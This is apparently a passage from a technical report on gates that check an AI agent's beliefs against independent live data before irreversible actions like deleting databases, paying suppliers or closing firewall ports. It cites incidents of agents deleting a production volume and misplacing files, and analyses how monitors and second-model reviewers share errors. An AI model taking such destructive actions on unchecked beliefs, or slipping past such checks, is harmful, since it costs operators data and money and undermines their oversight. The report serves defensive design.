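The remaining duplicates show that a postcondition check can itself read outdated data. The design has two other weak points. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate the request key partly from the current time window, so a retry in the next window gets a new key, and the service may treat it as a new request. The published procedure also reports failure if the outcome is still unknown when the retries run out. It should report "unknown", because an agent that believes a payment failed may start another one.

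### A command can run as written and still be wrong

Suppose StateMirror had rules for cloud databases and an agent proposed "delete db-7f3". The command requires db-7f3 to exist, the agent's credentials to be valid and the request to be correctly formed. All three conditions are met even if db-7f3 is the production database, so H is empty and the deletion goes ahead. The deletion of PocketOS's volume would have passed in the same way. StateMirror's test results don't cover such cases, because Shan and colleagues collected their examples by searching for failed actions, and a command that deletes the wrong database succeeds.

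*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this leaves out. It reports separately whether every call in a run could execute and whether the agent completed the task. On 164 simulated airline and retail tasks, a simple agent using GPT-5.4 produced fully executable runs 95% of the time, but none of the four agent designs tested with that model completed more than 51% of the tasks. So in at least 44% of the simple agent's runs, every call could execute and the task still failed. Some of these failures will have been due to poor decisions rather than false beliefs, but checking whether the calls could run would have missed them all.

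Agents can also recover from calls that don't execute. With one agent design based on Llama-4 Maverick, 138 of 148 successful runs on another benchmark contained an earlier invalid call. This fits StateMirror's trial, where blocking saved time but did not increase the number of solved tasks. The errors these tools catch most easily are often ones the agent would have noticed anyway.

To catch the wrong target, someone has to supply the condition that the command leaves out, such as "no production service uses this database". This condition can be part of the tool's definition. *Soteria* (2026) checks a whole plan before any of it runs, by working out what should be true after each step and comparing that with the next step's stated precondition. If the delete tool requires proof that the database is unused, a plan that never establishes this will fail the check. But Soteria derives these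 facts from descriptions of what the tools do, and the real system may differ. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checking the full plan can stop it before any irreversible step but requires the plan to be complete, while checking one action at a time suits an agent that plans as it goes.

The condition can also be a rule that the gate applies to live data. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests small read-only programs that look up the relevant database record before an agent changes it. In simulated airline tasks, the programs checked, for example, whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, and prevented a meaningful share of the silent failures. Most of these rules concern company policy, but the same kind of program can also look up which services use a database, provided someone thinks to write that rule.

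### Can a second model be the independent check?

A second language model could read the agent's plan and point out that db-7f3 looks like a production database, even if no one had written a rule to check for that. How much this adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Engineers faced the same question in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the outputs. The expected gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently.

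In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In 1984, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately from a single specification, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

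Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases if the failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same subtle mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student had tested for only one of these. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after another institute's experiment revealed ambiguities in it. Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everyone.

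Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. A repeat with AI agents has since produced a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents with 23 different models and had them write programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

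Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and outvoting it explains much of the improvement. Many of the other programs shared a geometrical error about the smallest circle that contains three points. If two of the three programs in a vote had that error, the majority was wrong too, so almost a third of the possible groups of three still failed on some cases, and the worst groups failed on 419. Programs by different agents or in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

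Language models that answer questions directly also share errors. When two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, as noted in the opening section. On a second set of questions, with more answer options, Kim and colleagues found agreement of 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance. They also showed that a model acting as a judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

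Majority voting can be less accurate than using one good model when the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong answers that would fool almost anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this effect in tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared errors than expected by chance. They also looked for ways to choose models that fail differently. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning shared just as many errors as other pairs. But pairs whose writing had fewer patterns in common,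 as measured by a compression program, had about half the corrected error overlap of the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167). Choosing models this way might therefore help, but Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether such pairs work better together.

Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, so a different model is a better reviewer than a second copy of the same one. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, three leading models shared few mistakes, partly because they differed in strictness. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions as requirements when it judged code. Pairing a strict reviewer with a lenient one produces more disagreement, but this does not mean that either has better information about the database.

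*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists several ways a designer can make a reviewer independent. The reviewer can work without seeing the first model's conversation, without remembering earlier reviews and without being subordinate to the first model. The designer can also choose a model from another developer, but this doesn't guarantee different errors.

Proving that two reviewers are independent enough is also very hard. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous deletion in 10,000. If they are independent, both will miss the same deletion once in 100 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 million dangerous deletions without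 a joint miss.

### What a probe adds

If db-7f3 is wrongly labeled "test", having more models read the label adds little to the first reading, but counting live connections provides new evidence. A model that ran the count itself would get the same evidence, but once the query has returned 340, ordinary code can compare that number with zero more predictably and with less compute.

Probes can fail too. They check only the conditions someone has written down, and most of StateMirror's misses came from conditions it never extracted. They can also connect to the wrong account or read an old copy of the data.

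A second model is more useful for finding what to check than for deciding the answer. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, although the majority often outvoted it. If one of five reviewers objects that db-7f3 might be serving customers, the gate should count the connections to db-7f3, even if the other four disagree.

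## Building a gate for agents that deploy, pay and reconfigure

Counting the connections to db-7f3 tests one belief before one deletion. An agent that runs a company's systems takes many kinds of action, so its gate needs a general procedure. The procedure below combines methods from the earlier cases. Engineers have tested most of its parts separately, but the combined procedure still needs testing.

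### From request to confirmed result

1. The agent submits the exact action and the beliefs it depends on, such as "delete db-7f3, because it is the test copy and nothing uses it".
2. The gate adds the beliefs that this kind of action always needs. For a deletion, one of them is that a recent backup exists somewhere the deletion will not reach.
3. The gate reads the facts behind each belief from a source that the agent cannot write to.
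4. It compares the readings with the beliefs. Depending on the source, it looks for an exact match, takes a vote, or calculates a residual and compares it with a threshold.
5. It admits the action if every belief holds and refuses it if the evidence clearly contradicts one. If a reading is missing or two sources conflict, it holds the action.
6. It runs the action itself, on condition that the state it has just read has not changed.
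7. It reads the system again to confirm the result.

The agent's own list of beliefs gives the gate something to test, but it omits anything the agent did not consider. The PocketOS agent, for example, may never have considered which environments its volume belonged to. So people have to write a standard list of beliefs to test for each kind of action in advance. They can draw on past incidents and on STPA, the hazard analysis method from the opening section. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies in five countries wrote together, recommends STPA for systems of AI agents.

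Letting an action run only if the state it was checked against still holds prevents a repeat of Amazon's October 2025 outage, in which a program applied a plan long after checking it. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes comparing the live state with the evidence immediately before a change runs. This leaves a short gap between the comparison and the change, which a conditional write closes if the service supports it. *OpenKedge* (2026) adds temporary credentials that permit only the approved change, so if a script then fills in the wrong identifier, the provider should reject the command.

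When a step's result differs from what the agent expected, the rest of its plan may also be wrong. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes software that checks the page after each step a web agent takes and compares it with the predicted effect. If they differ, the software discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the actual state. This rule would have stopped Gemini CLI from moving file after file into a folder that did not exist. The final check also needs a rule about what counts as evidence. The checker in *StateAct* rejects evidence found only in a side file the agent created, and looks for the result in the file or database the task named.

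### Three worked actions

The table shows how the procedure applies to releasing new software, paying a $4,800 invoice and closing a port on a firewall. A firewall controls which network traffic may pass, and a port is a numbered entrance for one kind of traffic.

| Action | Belief | Independent source | Test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy version 42 | This package passed the tests | The test system's record | The code calculated from the package's contents matches | Refuse |
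| Deploy version 42 | The servers now run version 41 | The servers themselves | Every server reports 41 | Hold and plan again |
| Deploy version 42 | The new version works for customers | Error counts from the load balancer | Errors in the first 1,000 requests stay below a limit | Return to version 41 |
| Pay a supplier | The company owes $4,800 | Purchase order and warehouse receipt | Units received times agreed price equals the invoice | Hold and ask the buyer |
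| Pay a supplier | The account belongs to the supplier | The bank's payee check | The name matches | Hold and phone a number already on file |
| Pay a supplier | Nobody has paid this invoice | The bank's list of sent and pending payments | No payment carries this invoice number | Refuse |
| Close a firewall port | Nothing uses the port | The firewall's traffic counters | No connections for 35 days | Leave the port open and log its traffic |
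| Close a firewall port | Engineers can still reach the firewall | A test connection from another network | The connection works after the change | The firewall restores the old rule after 10 minutes |

Nobody can look up whether version 42 will work for customers, so the gate lets a small share of requests through and treats the outcome as a measurement. If version 41 fails on 1% of requests, 1,000 requests to version 42 should produce about 10 errors. The typical chance variation is

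√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

Setting the limit three times that far above the expected number puts it at about 19 errors. This test misses a version that miscalculates customers' bills without producing an error, so a release that affects billing also needs a comparison of the billed amounts.

For the invoice, suppose the company ordered 400 units at $12 each and the warehouse recorded receiving 380. The goods received are worth $4,560, which leaves a residual of $240. The supplier may have sent too few units, or the warehouse may have miscounted, so the gate holds the payment until a person finds out which.

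The firewall check needs 35 days of counters because a payroll program connects only once a month. A week of counters would show zero and wrongly suggest that nothing uses the port. Even 35 days would miss a program that runs once a year, so the firewall should keep the old rule ready. The timer has to run on the firewall itself, because a bad change can also cut off the gate. A route change allows a further check like the one in CrossCheck. If the agent moves 60 units of traffic to another link, about 60 units should disappear from the old link and appear on the new one.

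### Finding independent readings in software

Refinery engineers can rely on conservation of mass, but software has few such laws, and no equation predicts whether db-7f3 is a test copy. Most beliefs in the table don't need an equation because they can be compared with recorded facts. Bookkeeping supplies relations for checking some of the others, such as the one about the invoice. But software mostly lacks relations that expose faults nobody thought of. A mass balance at Texas City would have revealed the false level reading whatever its cause, whereas a lookup tests only the belief it was written to test.

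The readings also have to describe the system's current state. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a gate that compares stored codes before it allows an action. The code for the system's state initially summarises configuration settings, not what is currently in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The paper acknowledges that a match shows only agreement with a stored snapshot. A gate like this could allow db-7f3 to be deleted an hour after the database went into production.

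*OpenKedge* uses live data instead. When an agent asks to shut down an AWS virtual server, the software checks what the server is connected to and whether it is receiving traffic. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) collects information from inventories, incident records, ownership records and a map of which systems depend on each other.

Several of these sources may share one provider's API. Both kinds of evidence in *OpenKedge* come from AWS services, so if the gate's credentials belong to the wrong account, both may accurately describe the wrong server. *GURU* (2026) describes a similar problem in nuclear digital controls, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

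How much it matters that the agent and the gate use the same API depends on the error. Picking the wrong identifier doesn't change the provider's records, so the gate can catch that mistake by checking them. Railway's API could have shown that PocketOS's volume held production data. If the provider's records may be wrong, the gate needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the application's logs or a test request sent from a customer's side. A reasonable rule is to confirm the account before every reading and to require outside evidence only for irreversible actions.

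Providers also change their APIs. Suppose an update renames the field that holds the number of connections, and the gate's query starts to return an empty result. If the gate treats an empty result as zero, it will approve the deletion of any database. To catch this, the gate can send the same query about a production database that always has connections. If that count is missing or zero, the query is broken and the gate should hold the action. The gate also needs a rule for accepting the source's data again once someone has repaired it, as the case of HAKUTO-R's rangefinder showed.

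### When a check is worth the delay

Let p be the chance that a belief is false, L the loss if the agent acts on it, and C the cost of the delay while the gate checks. Acting at once costs pL on average, so it is cheaper than a reliable check only if

p < C / L

If the delay costs $50 and the loss would be $1,000,000, the limit is

50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005

The agent may skip the check only if fewer than one in 20,000 such beliefs are false. To establish this with 95% confidence, a team would have to examine about 60,000 comparable actions without finding a false belief. For a loss this large, checking every time is simpler.

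An undo function changes the calculation because it reduces L. Suppose the hosting company keeps a deleted database for 48 hours, recovery works 99% of the time, and a recovery costs $500. The average loss from a wrong deletion is then

0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ $10,500

and the limit rises to about 0.005, almost 100 times as high. The table uses the same $50 delay for four actions, with invented losses.

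| Action | Average loss if the belief is false | Act without checking if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a test server | $20 | 1 (always) |
| Deploy a release with automatic rollback | $2,000 | 0.025 |
| Delete a database with a tested 48-hour undo | $10,500 | 0.005 |
| Delete a database permanently | $1,000,000 | 0.00005 |

The assumption that an undo will work is also a belief about the system. Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay, but the API that PocketOS's agent used did not. The gate should therefore use the lower loss only if someone has tested recovery for the exact command the agent will send.

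### Ten true alarms among 700 false ones

A check that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 10 of them rest on a false belief. The gate's check detects 95.8% of false beliefs and rejects 7% of true ones, the rates that Althoubi measured on shell commands with planted errors. The daily alarms are

true alarms: 10 × 0.958 ≈ 10

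false alarms: 9,990 × 0.07 ≈ 700

Only about one alarm in 74 is true. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes 59 hours a day. Reviewers under that load are likely to start approving without reading. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends a similar calculation for safely running operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Its *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

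At $50 per delay, the check's 700 false alarms cost about $35,000 a day. It prevents almost 10 wrong actions a day, so it pays for itself only if a wrong action costs more than about $3,650 on average. By that measure, it is worth using before both kinds of deletion in the table, but not before restarting a test server or deploying a release with automatic rollback. For those two, the gate can rely on exact tests that rarely raise false alarms, let the action run, and undo it if the result is wrong.

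A gate should therefore check actions more strictly when they are harder to reverse. If only 500 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible and the gate applies the noisy check only to those, false alarms fall to about 35 a day. If errors are equally common in reversible and irreversible actions, the share of alarms that are true stays the same, but each true alarm now prevents an irreparable loss.

A different test can also improve the share of alarms that are true. If the gate sends every alarm to a second, different probe that confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 9 true and 7 false alarms remain, few enough for a person to review carefully. However, missed detections rise from about 0.4 a day to 0.9. These figures also depend on the two probes making unrelated mistakes. If both read the same outdated inventory, the second may confirm most of the false alarms.

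The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* describes software that requires three approvals from at least two classes of evaluator for a low-risk change, and four from at least three classes for a high-risk one. Evaluators that examine dependencies can also veto changes to protected resources. Requiring different classes is sensible, but it helps catch false beliefs only if the evaluators also read different data.

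### Run-time assurance

Aircraft designers have a method, called run-time assurance, for using software that is too complex to certify. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo describe it as a design in which an internal monitor acts when it detects a violation. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor transfers control from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. The trusted controller may perform less well, but it is simple enough for engineers to establish that it is safe. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name Simplex to a 1998 paper on control systems.

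ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), known as F3269, applies the idea to drones. It defines four trusted parts around the untrusted software:

- The input manager checks incoming data. One of its methods compares independent measurements using a model of how the aircraft behaves, which is analytical redundancy.
- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the untrusted software or both.
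- The switch determines which commands reach the aircraft.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state or returns it to one.

A cargo drone studied by the German Aerospace Center, for example, has a virtual fence around its permitted area. If the drone crosses the fence, the monitor ends the flight so that the drone cannot reach a populated area. If crossing the limit is dangerous, the monitor has to act earlier. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in the half second its electronics take to respond. If it then needs 60 metres to turn, the monitor has to act at least 70 metres before the limit.

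Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain that every operating condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit operation in that condition. The trusted parts also have to meet the safety standard that would otherwise apply to the untrusted software.

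In a gate for an AI agent, independent readings serve as the input manager, the decision to admit or hold an action as the safety monitor, and the fallback as the recovery function. The decision and the fallback are of little use without trustworthy readings. On the A320 near Perpignan, the trusted stall protections could not work because two sensors were frozen.

The timing fits less well. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that safety monitors usually guard continuous or reactive controllers, whereas a cloud gate has to judge a single change before it happens. A monitor can intervene during the several seconds a drone takes to approach its fence, but not halfway through a delete command. The gate therefore has to predict a command's effect, and its prediction is only as good as its list of conditions.

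The resulting guarantee is also weaker than it is for a drone. Engineers can calculate how far a drone travels while turning, but they have no comparable equations for the consequences of deleting a database. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* describes its assurance as probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial plants, also separates the model from an independent evaluator but says it does not offer the formal guarantees of run-time assurance. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt such methods to language models.

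The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treated repeated use of the recovery function in one mission as a possible sign that the untrusted software was not working properly. Likewise, a gate that refuses several of an agent's requests within an hour should suspend the agent and alert a person. If the gate judged each request separately, an agent with a badly mistaken picture of the system would have many chances to get past the checks.

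### Choosing a fallback

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller typically either simply halts the system or runs a basic control routine. Software often has no obvious equivalent, because halting an agent halfway through a repair can prolong an outage.

Designers can often create safe stopping points by reordering the work. Suppose an agent has to move customers from an old database to a new one. It can first copy the existing records and send every new change to both databases. It can then move the customers across and delete the old database a month later. At least one complete database is available throughout, so the gate can stop the agent after any step without interrupting the service.

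Before a release, the gate should test whether the system can safely return to its previous state. If version 42 changes the format of stored records and version 41 cannot read the new format, going back to version 41 will break the service. If the test fails, the rollback listed in the table is unusable, and under the aviation rule the agent may not deploy version 42 until someone provides another fallback.

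Asking a person works only if somebody answers in time. Suppose a payment service fails at 2 a.m. and loses $10,000 an hour. The agent wants to restart it on a backup server, but two sources conflict about whether that server is healthy. Holding until an engineer arrives at 9 a.m. costs $70,000. If the backup server is healthy, restarting ends the outage almost at once. If it is not, the service stays down until 9 a.m. anyway and repairs add $20,000, for a total of $90,000. With h as the chance that the server is healthy, trying the restart is cheaper on average if

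(1 − h) × 90,000 < 70,000

which means that h has to be above about 22%. If the evidence supports a higher chance than that, the gate should admit the restart, watch the result and wake the engineer.

If the restart could corrupt the payment records, it might cost far more than $70,000, so the gate should keep the records read-only and show customers a message that payments are unavailable. The team has to work out such cases in advance, because nobody will have time to estimate the losses during an outage.

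### What official guidance and current products check

CISA's guidance, which nine agencies in seven countries published in December 2025, concludes that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. It also urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

Some of the guidance is about checking whether an AI system's output is true. Operators should learn to validate it with other sensors, such as temperature, vibration or voltage readings, and even with their own senses. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or other sensors' output to bring in a person. Operators should also set limits beyond which the plant returns to non-AI control. Refineries and airliners use the same methods, but under this guidance operators must choose the sensors and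 thresholds themselves.

The 2026 guidance on AI agents is mostly about permission. It recommends narrow access rights, fresh authentication before each privileged call and human approval for high-impact actions. It also warns that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at start-up. This resembles a stale reading, except that the outdated information is about what the agent may do rather than the state of the infrastructure.

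The agencies do recommend some ways to check whether an agent's output is true, such as confirming critical parts against multiple sources and using several independent monitors to compare its reports with system logs. They also suggest having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, which is a weaker check because language models often make the same mistakes. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, but this depends on the agent noticing its uncertainty. A gate can also stop an agent that is confident.

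Products and prototypes from the cloud and AI industries show a similar mix:

| Guidance or practice | What it checks about permission | What it checks about truth |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, operational technology | Human involvement in critical operations | AI output against other sensors |
| Australian Signals Directorate, AI agents | Access rights, identity and approval | Critical outputs against several sources, reports against logs |
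| *OpenKedge*, a prototype on AWS | Temporary credentials for one approved change | Live connections and traffic |
| Terraform's saved plans | Nothing, unless the team reviews the plan | Whether Terraform's own record has changed |
| Railway's 48-hour deletion delay | Nothing, although the dashboard also requires an administrator | Nothing, but it leaves time to find an error |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Signatures and spending limits | Whether the order matches the merchant's version |

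Permission checks are easier to standardise than truth checks because the same access rules can cover many systems, while a truth check has to fit the particular system. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that one layer cannot certify both compliance with policy and validity in the environment, because they become checkable at different stages. The paper supports this with argument rather than experiment, but the claim fits the PocketOS case, where a token had sufficient permissions but carried no information about what the volume contained.

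The 2026 guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that wants to go further should first run its gate in shadow mode, as Google did with CrossCheck, and plant false beliefs among the real requests. The trial would measure how often the gate raises false alarms on ordinary work and how often it misses the planted errors. The company could then replace the borrowed 95.8% and 7% with its own figures before it lets an agent delete a database or pay a supplier.
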